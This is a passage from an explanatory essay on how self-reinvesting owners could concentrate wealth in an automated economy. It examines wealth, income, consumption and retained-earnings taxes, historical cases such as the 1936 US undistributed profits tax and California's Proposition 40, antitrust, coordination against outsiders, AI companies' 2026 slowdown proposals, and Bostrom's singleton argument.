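Poor management is also a less dependable protection for everyone else than government intervention. An investor today can avoid Quincy's mistake by buying a cheap fund that holds shares in thousands of companies. If AI improves investment advice and helps people bind their heirs to a plan, as Trammell and Patel expect, fewer accumulators will ruin themselves, and stopping them will depend more on governments.

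Governments would also have less time to respond. Holdeen's first trust for the Unitarians dates from 1944, and the final ruling came 35 years later. In that time, a fund that reinvested everything at a 30% return would grow about 36,000-fold. If everyone else's wealth grew by 24% a year, the fund's share of the total would rise about eightfold before the court ruled. An accumulator that wanted to avoid a similar ruling could use a company instead of a trust. A company can last just as long, and the rules against perpetuities and accumulations do not generally stop it from retaining its profits.

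## Taxes on wealth and retained earnings

Taxes can apply to companies that the old limits on trusts did not cover, and governments can collect them every year without waiting for a court. But most taxes slow the growth of consumers as well as reinvestors, so a tax blunts selection only to the extent that it narrows the gap between their growth rates.

### What each tax does to the growth gap

The table applies several taxes to the usual pair, a pure reinvestor and a consumer who reinvests 80%, at a 30% return.

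| Tax | Reinvestor's growth | Consumer's growth | Years until the reinvestor holds 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 24% | 77 |
| 3% of wealth a year, on both | 27% | 21% | 77 |
| 50% of capital income, on both | 15% | 12% | 153 |
| 25% on consumption | 30% | 22.5% | 61 |
| 6% of wealth a year, on the reinvestor only | 24% | 24% | Never |

A flat wealth tax leaves the gap at six points. (If the consumer pays the tax first and then spends a fifth of the income that remains, the gap narrows slightly, to 5.4 points.)

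A flat tax on capital income shrinks the gap between the reinvestor's and the consumer's growth rates in proportion to the tax rate, provided the consumer spends less when its after-tax income falls. A consumer that spends 6% of its wealth every year regardless still grows six percentage points slower than the reinvestor. The tax must also apply to gains as they arise. The United States, like many countries, taxes a gain on shares only when the owner sells them, so a reinvestor that never sells can postpone the tax indefinitely, although the companies it owns still pay tax on their profits.

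A consumption tax hurts the consumer but not the pure reinvestor, which never pays it. The figure in the table assumes that the consumer keeps buying as much as before relative to its income, which now costs it a quarter of its income instead of a fifth. If it bought less to keep its spending at a fifth, the gap would stay at six points.

To close the gap, a government has to tax the reinvestor more heavily than the consumer. The extra wealth tax it needs is

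extra tax on the reinvestor = (difference in reinvestment rates) × r

For this pair, the wealth tax would have to be 1% a year when the return r is 5%, 6% when r is 30% and 20% when r is 100%. In each case the tax takes a fifth of the reinvestor's income. A 20% income tax that exempted the consumer would therefore have the same effect at any return, but legislators would have to raise a wealth tax as returns rose.

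Actual wealth taxes usually exempt fortunes below some threshold. If legislators fix the threshold in dollars, a fortune that keeps growing will eventually far exceed it. A consumer with $10 million whose wealth grows at a continuously compounded 24% a year passes $1 billion after about 19 years. Once both fortunes are far above the threshold, both pay nearly the same rate, and the gap returns.

A one-time levy does not change the gap in growth rates. If the reinvestor alone pays 5% of its wealth, the levy sets it back relative to the consumer by about ten months when r is 30% and about three months when r is 100%. To hold the gap at zero when r is 30%, the government would have to repeat the levy about every ten months.

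How the government uses the revenue can matter as much as the tax itself. A flat wealth tax can limit concentration if the government shares out the revenue equally. Suppose it taxes a reinvestor and a consumer 3% of their wealth each year and gives each of them half the proceeds. These equal payments increase the smaller fortune by a larger percentage. Even if the consumer spends a fifth of its payment, the reinvestor's share of their combined wealth stops rising at about 85%.

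### The American tax on undistributed profits

In March 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to tax the profits that companies kept. His administration wanted the new tax to replace the ordinary corporate income tax, but Congress kept the old tax and added the new one. Supporters argued that managers who had to pay out their profits and then ask investors for money would waste less of it.

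| Share of profit retained | Tax on that portion |
| --- | --- |
| First 10% | 7% |
| Next 10% | 12% |
| From 20% to 40% | 17% |
| From 40% to 60% | 22% |
| Above 60% | 27% |

This was close to a progressive tax on reinvestment. A company that retained all its profit after ordinary corporate tax owed 20.5% of that profit, and one that retained 80% owed 15.1%. If both earned a 30% return, the tax would have reduced the gap between their growth rates from 6 percentage points to about 4.4, and the takeover would have taken 105 years instead of 77.

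Calomiris and Hubbard (1993) report in *Internal Finance and Investment* that companies responded by cutting average retention from 23% of after-tax profit in 1935 to 15.1% in 1936. Companies with more than $50 million in assets cut theirs from 19.8% to 4.9%, while the smallest companies still retained 35.8%. The tax raised $145 million in its first year and $176 million in its second, roughly 15% of what the ordinary corporate tax raised.

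Small companies kept their profits because they had few other sources of money. Companies with under $5 million in assets that sold common stock typically spent 20% to 27% of the proceeds on brokers and other expenses, so paying the 27% rate could make sense. In a sample of 273 listed manufacturers, almost a quarter retained more than 40% of their profit despite the tax. These companies had median assets of $6.4 million, less than a third of the median for companies in the lowest tax brackets.

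Calomiris and Hubbard found that, for companies that retained more than 40% of their earnings, each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 27 cents of extra investment in buildings and equipment, after adjusting for investment opportunities. They found no such link for other companies. They interpret this as evidence that the companies that retained more were short of outside money, not badly managed. Those companies were also common in industries that later grew quickly, such as aircraft and tyres. One dominant company told a Brookings Institution survey that the tax gave it an unfair advantage over its smaller competitors.

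The tax therefore fell hardest on young companies, many of them probably much poorer than the companies they were trying to catch up with. It also applied to companies instead of their owners, so a wealthy shareholder could take a dividend, pay personal income tax on it, invest the rest elsewhere and still remain close to a pure reinvestor.

McGrattan (2010), in *Capital Taxation During the U.S. Great Depression*, attributes much wider damage to the tax, which in her model is the main cause of the second collapse of investment in the 1930s, beginning in 1937. But the model wrongly predicts that consumption rose at the start of the Depression, and the Federal Reserve also tightened credit in 1936 and 1937, so it is uncertain how much the tax contributed.

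She also describes how companies could avoid it by spending on advertising and research, which they could deduct from their taxable profits. A museum trustee observed in 1936 that many manufacturers had decided to spend more on both. A company could thus keep investing in its growth without showing any profit to retain.

Business opposition led Congress to cut the rates sharply in 1938, and the tax expired at the end of 1939.

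### Taxes on idle cash

The United States still has a narrower tax, the accumulated earnings tax. If a company retains profits beyond the reasonable needs of its business to spare its shareholders tax on dividends, the tax takes 20% of the excess. The first $250,000 is exempt, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Beware the Accumulated Earnings Tax* notes that this amount does not rise with inflation.

A company that spends all its profit on new factories can usually avoid the accumulated earnings tax by showing a business need. The tax falls on hoarded profit, which doesn't add to growth in the growth equation anyway. It also rarely affects large fortunes. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Lack of Cash to Pay a Dividend Does Not Exempt Corporation* (2016), the authorities in practice apply it only to small private companies, although The Tax Adviser's *A resurgence of the accumulated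 earnings tax?* (2022) discusses whether they might use it more.

South Korea tried something similar in 2015, after critics accused its large companies of hoarding cash. International Tax Review's *South Korea* explains that the government taxed retained earnings, net of investment, at 10% and encouraged companies to raise wages or pay dividends instead. Companies mostly responded with dividends. Wages did not rise much, and researchers disagree about whether investment rose or fell. The government later replaced this with a 20% tax, which raised about 1.07 trillion won from 4,382 companies in one year (Kim and Jang, *Tax Calculated on 4,382 Corporations Last Year*). Because both versions let companies deduct investment, a company that reinvested everything in equipment would have paid little or nothing.

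### Estonia taxes only what leaves the company

Since 2000, Estonian companies have owed no tax on their profits until they distribute them to their owners. Georgia and Latvia later adopted similar systems. Estonia's rate has been 22% of the distributed profit, before tax, since 2025.

For an owner who lives on dividends, Estonia's tax on distributed profits works much like a consumption tax. Under an ordinary 22% profit tax, a company that earns 30% and retains everything grows by 23.4%, while one that distributes a fifth of its after-tax profit grows by 18.7%. The first company takes 98 years to reach 99% of their combined wealth. Under the Estonian system, the first company grows by 30%. If the second uses a fifth of its profit to cover dividends and the tax on them, it grows by 24%, and the first reaches 99% in 77 years.

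In 2011, Jaan Masso, Jaanika Meriküll and Priit Vahter compared Estonian companies with others in the Baltic region. They found that Estonian companies held more cash and borrowed less after the reform, which may have helped them survive the financial crisis. The evidence that they also invested more was weaker. Dutta and Radner's model of bankruptcy would predict such resilience.

### How owners respond to wealth taxes

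A wealth tax slows an owner's growth only if the owner pays it. If a reinvestor can hide half its wealth, a 6% tax takes only 3% of the total, and half the growth gap remains.

Swiss cantons tax wealth every year, mostly at rates below 1%, and rely heavily on taxpayers to declare their financial assets. Marius Brülhart and colleagues compared cantons and found that cutting the tax by one percentage point raised declared wealth by at least 43% after six years. People moving between cantons explained about a quarter of the effect and house prices about a fifth. Extra saving could explain little of the rest, which suggests that much of the response was a change in what people reported. Reporting would probably change less in a country where banks send account balances to the tax office.

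Moving abroad seems less common. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, research on Scandinavia by Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that each percentage point of wealth tax reduced the number of very wealthy residents by about 2%.

Even a small exodus could matter eventually. If the Scandinavian figure held at much higher tax rates, a 6% tax would drive out about 12% of the wealthiest owners. Suppose the wealthiest owners are all pure reinvestors with equal fortunes who earn 30% a year. The fortunes of those who leave grow by 30% a year and the fortunes of those who stay grow by 24%, so the emigrants hold half of the group's wealth after 33 years. Selection then favours owners who are willing to move, and a holding company has none of the family and friends that may keep an ordinary billionaire in place.

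Leonard Wossnig's simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* follows households, companies, a government and foreign owners as machines take over more tasks. Some households persistently earn higher returns than others, and when people die, poorer newcomers replace them. Without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1% own about 24% of it. Taxing wealth lowers the Gini to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income leaves it almost unchanged.

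The simulation probably understates avoidance. It uses a different Swiss estimate, based on how taxpayers cluster just below thresholds, and a one-point tax shrinks the declared tax base by only about 0.75%, far less than Brülhart and colleagues' main result suggests. The model also assumes that everything companies can produce is used and that owners eventually die, so it cannot show how well a wealth tax would restrain an immortal reinvestor.

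Wossnig's main conclusion concerns the AI's owners, who in the simulation collect a licence fee equal to about an eighth of output. If they live abroad, they gradually acquire about 70% of the host country's capital, and a wealth tax on residents does not apply to them. The host would have to tax the fee itself, for example by withholding part of each payment before it leaves the country. A country like Britain may therefore need a different tax from the United States, where many of the owners live.

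### California's billionaire tax

On November 3, 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The tax would have excluded most real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. Billionaires could have spread their payments over five years for an extra charge, and 90% of the money would have gone to health care.

California Budget & Policy Center's *New Analysis* counted roughly 250 billionaires in the state, with a combined wealth of $2 trillion. The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, or 5% of that wealth. In *Proposition 40* (2026), the state Legislative Analyst's Office predicted tens of billions of dollars, and a possible loss of up to $1 billion a year in income tax if billionaires left or rearranged their affairs.

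To discourage billionaires from leaving, the measure would have applied to any who lived in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote. The Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page still began cutting ties with the state, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years, and arranged with Meta to pay the tax without losing his stake in the company.

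Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count available on November 9. Hwang (2026), in *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*, reported that billionaires had spent $378 million against it. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, and Brin alone gave more than $100 million. If the tax would have raised $50 billion, its opponents spent less than one cent for each dollar they stood to lose. Spending was only one reason for the result. Governor Gavin Newsom and several groups usually allied with Democrats also opposed the tax, partly because they feared losing the income tax that billionaires already pay.

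The companion measure, Proposition 42, may matter more. Voters narrowly approved it, and it bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) found in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that billionaires supplied most of its funding, about $159 million. Only another ballot measure, not the legislature, can undo the ban, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Supporters of the wealth tax have talked about trying again in 2028.

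Even if Proposition 40 had passed, a fortune growing by 30% a year would have made up the tax in about two months. Proposition 42's ban has no end date and blocks the kind of annual tax that could close a growth gap. It still allows income taxes, which were more popular in 2026. Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners.

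### Proposals for an automated economy

Trammell and Patel think full automation could make redistribution easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of what they earn to encourage hard work. People also tend to see inequality from inherited capital as less fair than inequality from wages. Their main proposal is a steeply progressive tax on capital, which they consider almost the only way to stop inequality from growing without limit.

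They prefer a tax on capital to a progressive tax on consumption for two reasons. If a government could not promise to keep consumption tax rates fixed, rich people might delay spending until rates fell. Also, only a tax on capital spreads ownership and the power that comes with it. They consider the two taxes otherwise roughly equivalent, since every invested dollar will eventually pay for consumption. That assumption is reasonable for families but not for a pure reinvestor, which never consumes.

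Trammell and Patel also favour heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones, perhaps including a payment to every baby. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had expected to spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than a tax on the living. But the rate has to be high because the tax is collected so rarely. If fortunes change hands every 30 years, closing a six-point gap in annual growth requires a tax of about 83% on the reinvestor's estate, and closing a 20-point gap requires 99.8%. An inheritance tax also doesn't apply to companies and perpetual trusts, which have no heirs.

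A third idea is to make individuals spend a minimum amount, as American law requires of foundations. If the government confiscates whatever people were required to spend but didn't, the rule is the same as a 100% tax on saving above a limit. Like the foundation rule, a requirement to spend 5% of wealth would have little effect when returns are high. At a 100% return, the reinvestor would still hold 99% of the pair's combined wealth after 31 years. Requiring everyone to spend at least a fifth of their income would close this gap at any return.

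Any rule that requires owners to spend needs a definition of spending. Trammell and Patel expect some people to satisfy the rule with things that resemble investment, such as research. An owner might also pay generous fees to a friendly company that reinvests them. Forcing people to consume things they do not want is also wasteful if the government could tax the money and use it for something better.

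Land taxes avoid some of these problems, because owners cannot move land abroad or respond by producing less of it. But they could raise little while natural resources receive only about 5% of world income. If the average return on wealth were 30% and all income came from wealth, a tax that took all resource income would raise only 1.5% of wealth a year. A higher tax would give land a negative value, and owners would abandon it. A reinvestor who owned only machines would pay no land tax directly.

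Other proposals would tax AI itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI models, and the investor Mark Cuban has suggested a charge on each token. Critics of a token tax say that AI companies decide what counts as a token, and that prices fall too quickly for a fixed charge. If prices fell tenfold a year, a charge that began at 5% of the price would exceed the price within two years.

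In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) instead propose taxing the value that software and robots add, at a higher rate for companies that displace workers and a lower one for those that train them. Companies would have to work out how much of each task's value came from people, software, robots and data, and nobody has yet shown that they can do this reliably. Taxes of this kind lower the return on AI for owners whether or not they reinvest, so at best they shrink the growth gap as an income tax does.

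Syed and colleagues would put part of the revenue into a public fund, along with 1% to 5% of the shares of companies that receive major public grants, computing power or contracts. If it reinvested all its income, the fund could grow as fast as any private reinvestor with the same return, but it would fall behind once it started paying dividends to citizens.

### The efficiency case against taxing capital

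Many economists long believed that governments should not tax capital income in the long run. Kenneth Judd in 1985 and Christophe Chamley in 1986 developed models in which the best tax rate eventually falls to zero, even if the government cares mainly about workers who own no capital.

The usual explanation is that a tax on capital income compounds. After one year at a 5% return, a 30% tax leaves a saver with 1.4% less than they would have had without it. After 40 years, it leaves them with 44% less, or 94% less if the return is 30%. Such a tax discourages people from saving for the distant future, and less saving means fewer machines and, in an economy that still needs workers, lower wages.

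Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that Judd's and Chamley's models do not establish that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. In Judd's model, the best long-run tax is positive if savers are reluctant to shift consumption between periods. When such savers expect higher taxes later, they save more now to protect their future consumption, so the government does best to raise taxes over time. If savers are more flexible, the best tax does fall to zero, but possibly only after centuries of high rates. In Chamley's model, the government can tax capital only up to a maximum rate, and under some conditions it should keep the tax at that maximum forever.

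A tax cannot discourage a pure reinvestor from saving, because it saves everything at any tax rate, but the tax still leaves it with less to invest. This may be expensive in an AK economy, where growth depends directly on how much people reinvest. If a government moves $100 million from the reinvestor to the 80% saver, the money grows to about $1.1 billion after ten years instead of $2 billion. Part of the difference is consumption, which is presumably the purpose of an economy.

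Trammell and Patel agree that taxing capital would reduce growth more after full automation than it does today. They describe a flat consumption tax, with the proceeds shared equally, that would not reduce growth in an AK economy. But it would only delay the complete concentration of wealth. If large investors earn higher returns, it would be most efficient for one owner to hold all the capital, so the case for a progressive tax has to rest on something other than efficiency, such as the danger of concentrated power.

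In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what happens if autonomous AI systems come to own and use most resources. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting a forest, where the owner must decide how much to cut now and how much to leave growing.

A government could take $100 million from an AI-owned fortune today, or leave that money to grow by 30% and take $130 million next year. If people discount the future at 5%, the second option is worth about $124 million today. The same argument applies each year that the return stays above the discount rate. A government that only wanted the most revenue would keep waiting while the AI systems' share of wealth grew, and might eventually be unable to collect.

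### Capital that can leave

A government can tax people where they live or tax capital where it operates. The second method reaches foreign owners, but it also gives them a reason to build elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect this problem to grow under full automation.

Owners can shift capital abroad without shipping machines, by leaving existing machines in place and building new ones in another country. Suppose an investor has $1 billion of machines in each of two countries, and the first raises its taxes. Ignoring the taxes themselves, if the investor maintains the old machines there but reinvests all income in the second country, the second will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at a 5% return, 16 months at 30% or five months at 100%. The shift is faster if machines wear out or become obsolete quickly, because the owner can replace them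 elsewhere.

Skilled workers also tie capital to places today, since a chip factory needs engineers nearby. Robots could run a factory almost anywhere with enough energy and materials, perhaps including international waters or space. But data centres need large power supplies, which take time to build, and a country with cheap energy could charge owners for access to it.

Tax havens have so far stayed small, because a country's economy depends mainly on its population and technology. Their small size makes them easy to threaten. In 2010 the United States passed a law that imposed a 30% tax on payments from America to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel worry that a haven in an automated economy could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. A haven that began with 1% of the world's capital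 would hold half of it after 77 years if it grew six percentage points a year faster than everywhere else, or after 23 years if it grew 20 points faster.

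## Coordination and regulation that restrain accumulation

A tax haven that draws capital away from its neighbours is one case of a wider problem. Suppose all the world's owners earn 30% a year on their wealth and would like to grow more slowly. If they all agree to grow by 10% a year, each can consume two-thirds of its income without losing wealth share. But an owner that secretly keeps growing by 30% gains on the others, so each has a reason to break the agreement. An owner that expects others to cheat has a further reason, because it would fall behind if it complied.

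A pure reinvestor that cares only about its wealth share gets nothing from such an agreement, since it has no use for the extra consumption. It might still join if it thought fast growth endangered it, but otherwise the others would have to force it to join.

### One outsider can undo the agreement

Suppose a coalition with 95% of the world's wealth limits its growth to 10% a year, while an outsider with the other 5% grows by 30%. The outsider catches up after

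ln(95/5) / (0.30 − 0.10) ≈ 15 years

and holds 99% of the world's wealth 23 years later. Recruiting more members helps surprisingly little. Against a coalition that starts with 99.9%, the outsider still needs only 35 years to catch up.

The coalition could stop the outsider from gaining share by dropping the limit and returning to 30% growth once the outsider held 10% of the wealth. But the outsider would reach 10% in less than four years, so the agreement would last no longer than that.

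To maintain the limit, the coalition has to cut the outsider's annual growth rate by 20 percentage points. One way is to inspect the outsider and confiscate part of its wealth each time inspectors catch it growing too fast. If they catch it once every T years on average, they must take a fraction 1 − e^(−0.2·T) of its wealth each time.

| Average time between detections | Share of wealth to confiscate each time |
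| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 18% |
| 2 years | 33% |
| 5 years | 63% |
| 10 years | 86% |
| 20 years | 98% |

Slow detection also makes the penalty harder to collect. An outsider that avoids inspectors for ten years holds 28% of the world's wealth and may be able to fight back. Punishment also burdens whoever carries it out, so each member would prefer to leave it to the others. Trammell and Patel see some hope, which they call tenuous, that AI might detect cheating sooner and help governments commit to punishments they would otherwise be tempted to abandon.

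The coalition could instead control something the outsider needs. Suppose every machine requires a chip that only coalition members make, and machines wear out at 10% a year. To grow by 30% a year, the outsider must buy enough chips each year to build new machines equal to 40% of its stock. The coalition can hold it to 10% growth by selling it half that number. This works until the outsider learns to make its own chips or finds a member willing to sell it more for the very good price it can offer.

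### Antitrust, utility regulation and caps on inputs

A government can enforce limits within its country that competitors could not enforce on each other. Its rules can slow the largest firm or protect it, depending on how they treat firms entering the market.

Antitrust law sometimes acts directly against reinvestment. In 1945 an American appeals court ruled that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market for new aluminium, of which it supplied about 90%. Judge Learned Hand objected partly to Alcoa's practice of adding capacity ahead of demand, which kept newcomers out. The government then transferred most of the aluminium plants it had built during the war to two competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser. By 1950 Alcoa owned about half of American aluminium capacity.

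Merger rules also restrict market leaders most. To measure concentration, American regulators use an index that adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. The index rises by 2 × 30 × 5 = 300 points if a firm with 30% of the market buys one with 5%, but by only 50 if two firms with 5% each merge. The regulators' 2023 guidelines presumed a merger unlawful if it raised the index by more than 100 points and left one firm with over 30% of the market, which covers the first deal but not the second.

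These rules slow a firm within its market and help its rivals, but they barely affect the firm's owners. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in each successor company and grew richer as their prices rose. An owner whose company is barred from expanding further in aluminium can still use the dividends to buy a railway.

Utility regulation limits the return itself. A regulator typically lets an electricity company charge enough to collect

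running costs + depreciation + allowed return × value of its equipment

A company with $10 billion of equipment and an allowed return of 7% can earn $700 million a year. If it reinvests everything in the same business, it grows by 7% a year, while a company that earns 30% elsewhere and reinvests 80% of its earnings grows by 24%. The regulator's cap slows the company's growth, but in exchange the company usually gets a territory that no competitor may enter.

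The allowed return can also encourage accumulation. In 1962 Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that a company allowed 7% on money that costs it 5% gains $20 million a year from each extra $1 billion of equipment, even if customers hardly need it. Later studies disagree about how much utilities overbuild in practice. Regulators also couldn't hold the return at 7% in an economy where everyone else earned 30%. In the 1944 Hope Natural Gas case, the Supreme Court held that a utility's owners should earn about as much as owners of businesses with similar risks. Otherwise, few people would lend to utilities or buy their shares.

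A cap on a scarce input is the least predictable of these tools. Data centres were using a growing share of Singapore's electricity when it stopped approving new ones in 2019. When approvals resumed, companies had to compete for a small amount of new capacity, and in 2023 Singapore provisionally gave about 80 megawatts to four applicants. Existing data centres already had more than 1,000 megawatts, and their owners had faced almost no new competitors during the pause. Developers who could not build in Singapore went to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia.

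Who benefits from a cap depends on how the government divides the power allowed under it. Imagine a limit of 1,000 megawatts in a country where the largest company uses 400. If companies keep what they have, the cap locks in the leader's 40% share. If the government auctions the power every year, the company that consumes the least of its income may have the most to bid, much as a pure reinvestor can outbid everyone for land. Only a separate limit on each company, say 200 megawatts, would make the leader give up power to its rivals.

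### Rival AI companies try to slow down

In 2026 the leading AI companies began discussing limits on their own expansion. The proposals are meant to improve safety, not to regulate wealth, but the companies face the same temptation as the owners in the example. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

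On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive urged the whole industry to slow down to give work on preventing risks time to catch up with what the models could do (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies in federal court in California. They allege that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

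Huamani (2026), in a longer version of the AP story, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They object to what they call "collective restraint". That distinction makes sense for ordinary goods, since firms that agree to produce less usually want to raise prices. It works less well here, because companies are least tempted to cheat when they all slow down together. Companies can still ask the government to limit all of them, and the plaintiffs do not oppose that either, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

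Anthropic then tried slowing down alone. On November 30 it said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). As an experiment, the company also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. For future legislation, Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days.

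The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

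The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. In terms of the growth equation, the company has put off one purchase without reducing its reinvestment rate.

The waits do little for a similar reason. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is more a check of its arithmetic than independent evidence. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promise to slowing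 a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

A company can maintain restraint this mild on its own because it gives up so little. Amodei believes that competition can also reward larger sacrifices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that once a few had done so, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. If a company gives up 5% of its reinvestment for safety, the talent it attracts has to raise its return from 30% to about 31.6% to make up for it. Talent may make up for cheap safety measures, but is much less likely to make up for a long pause.

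OpenAI proposed a joint approach on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would rise over time, and that developers would have to show their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of proposing no limits.

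An agreement needs to limit something that outsiders can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. But a single number cannot capture everything that makes a model capable, so a company could cheat by keeping its perplexity above the limit and improving its model in other ways.

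Shared limits could also change how far ahead the leading company is. If a limit rises for everyone at once, a company with a six-month lead that waits four months at the limit keeps only two months of it. If each company must instead prove its own safeguards, and each needs four months to do so, the lead stays at six months. The leader may even gain if it can afford a bigger safety team. This may be one reason agreement is difficult. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to accept one.

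Even if all the American companies agreed, they would still face an outsider. If the leaders are L months ahead of a rival and move at a fraction k of its speed, their lead lasts

L / (1 − k) months

A six-month lead would allow a year at half speed, and five years at half speed would require a lead of two and a half years. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. He therefore wants an early pause, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

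Amodei's own plan includes versions of all three ways to hold back an outsider. Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would monitor each company, the government could block a dangerous model, and the United States would keep restricting exports to China while seeking an agreement on safety. Monitoring is the furthest along. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators and that a White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Nobody yet has the authority to punish a company in another country for going too fast.

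### A single authority and the race for space

Bostrom argued in 2004 that only one kind of arrangement could permanently solve the outsider problem. He imagined agents that only work and expand competing with "eudaemonic" agents, which are conscious and spend some resources on things they enjoy for their own sake, such as friendship, art and games. If competition favours the agents that only work and expand, society can either prevent them from arising or change the rules so that they no longer win.

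Bostrom thought that trying to prevent purely competitive agents from emerging would fail. Even agents that copy themselves without errors can change as they learn, and some people alive today would already give up leisure to get ahead. The alternative is to change the rules, for example by taxing purely competitive agents and subsidising the others. Bostrom preferred this to a ban because purely competitive agents can be useful. For example, a robot that owns property but feels nothing might still make everyone else richer.

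But a country that did this alone would lose wealth share to its rivals, as the 80% saver does to the pure reinvestor. A government that foresaw this might abandon the policy long before it fell far behind. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could keep such rules in place. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. *The Future of Darwinism* reports that he thought life from Earth would probably form a singleton eventually.

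Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models what might happen in space without coordination. Colonists settle a star system, use its resources to launch more ships, and compete to reach the next system first. Suppose systems are ten light-years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. Colonists who spend ten years at each stop advance ten light-years every 30 years, while those who stay for a century to enjoy the system take 120 years to cover the same distance. After 1,200 years, the first group has spread four times as far and could have claimed 64 times the volume. The colonists at the frontier will therefore be those who hurried, even if most colonists would rather stay longer.

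One reply to Hanson's model is that colonists who want to enjoy themselves can hurry now and enjoy themselves later. The model is also mainly about the frontier, and people who settle behind it may behave differently. A treaty that divided up space before anyone left would remove much of the reason to race, but someone would have to enforce it. If a ship left illegally at 99% of the speed of light and police followed a year later at 99.9%, they would take about 110 years to catch it. Enforcers would therefore have to stop illegal ships before launch, which means watching everyone who could build one.

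Bostrom wrote that nobody knows whether competition will eliminate what people value. A eudaemonic group that could defend its property might survive indefinitely while its share of the total shrank. Bostrom still counted that as a disaster, because the competitive agents would use up resources that could have gone to something better. Someone who cares mainly about how well the group lives, and not about its share, could reasonably disagree.

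The more serious objection is that the authority could become dangerous. Unlike a bad government today, a bad singleton would have no rivals that might defeat it and no neighbours to which its citizens could flee. Even if the chance of it turning permanently oppressive were only 1% a year, the chance over a century would be 63%. Hanson adds that large organisations tend to decay with age, and that a world government would have no competitor to replace it.

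Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might make a permanent global tyranny more likely. In response to part of this worry, he said a singleton could be minimal, leaving people free to experiment and stepping in only when something threatened its basic rules. But even a minimal singleton would need to monitor the whole world to know when to step in, and a tyrant could use the same monitoring system.
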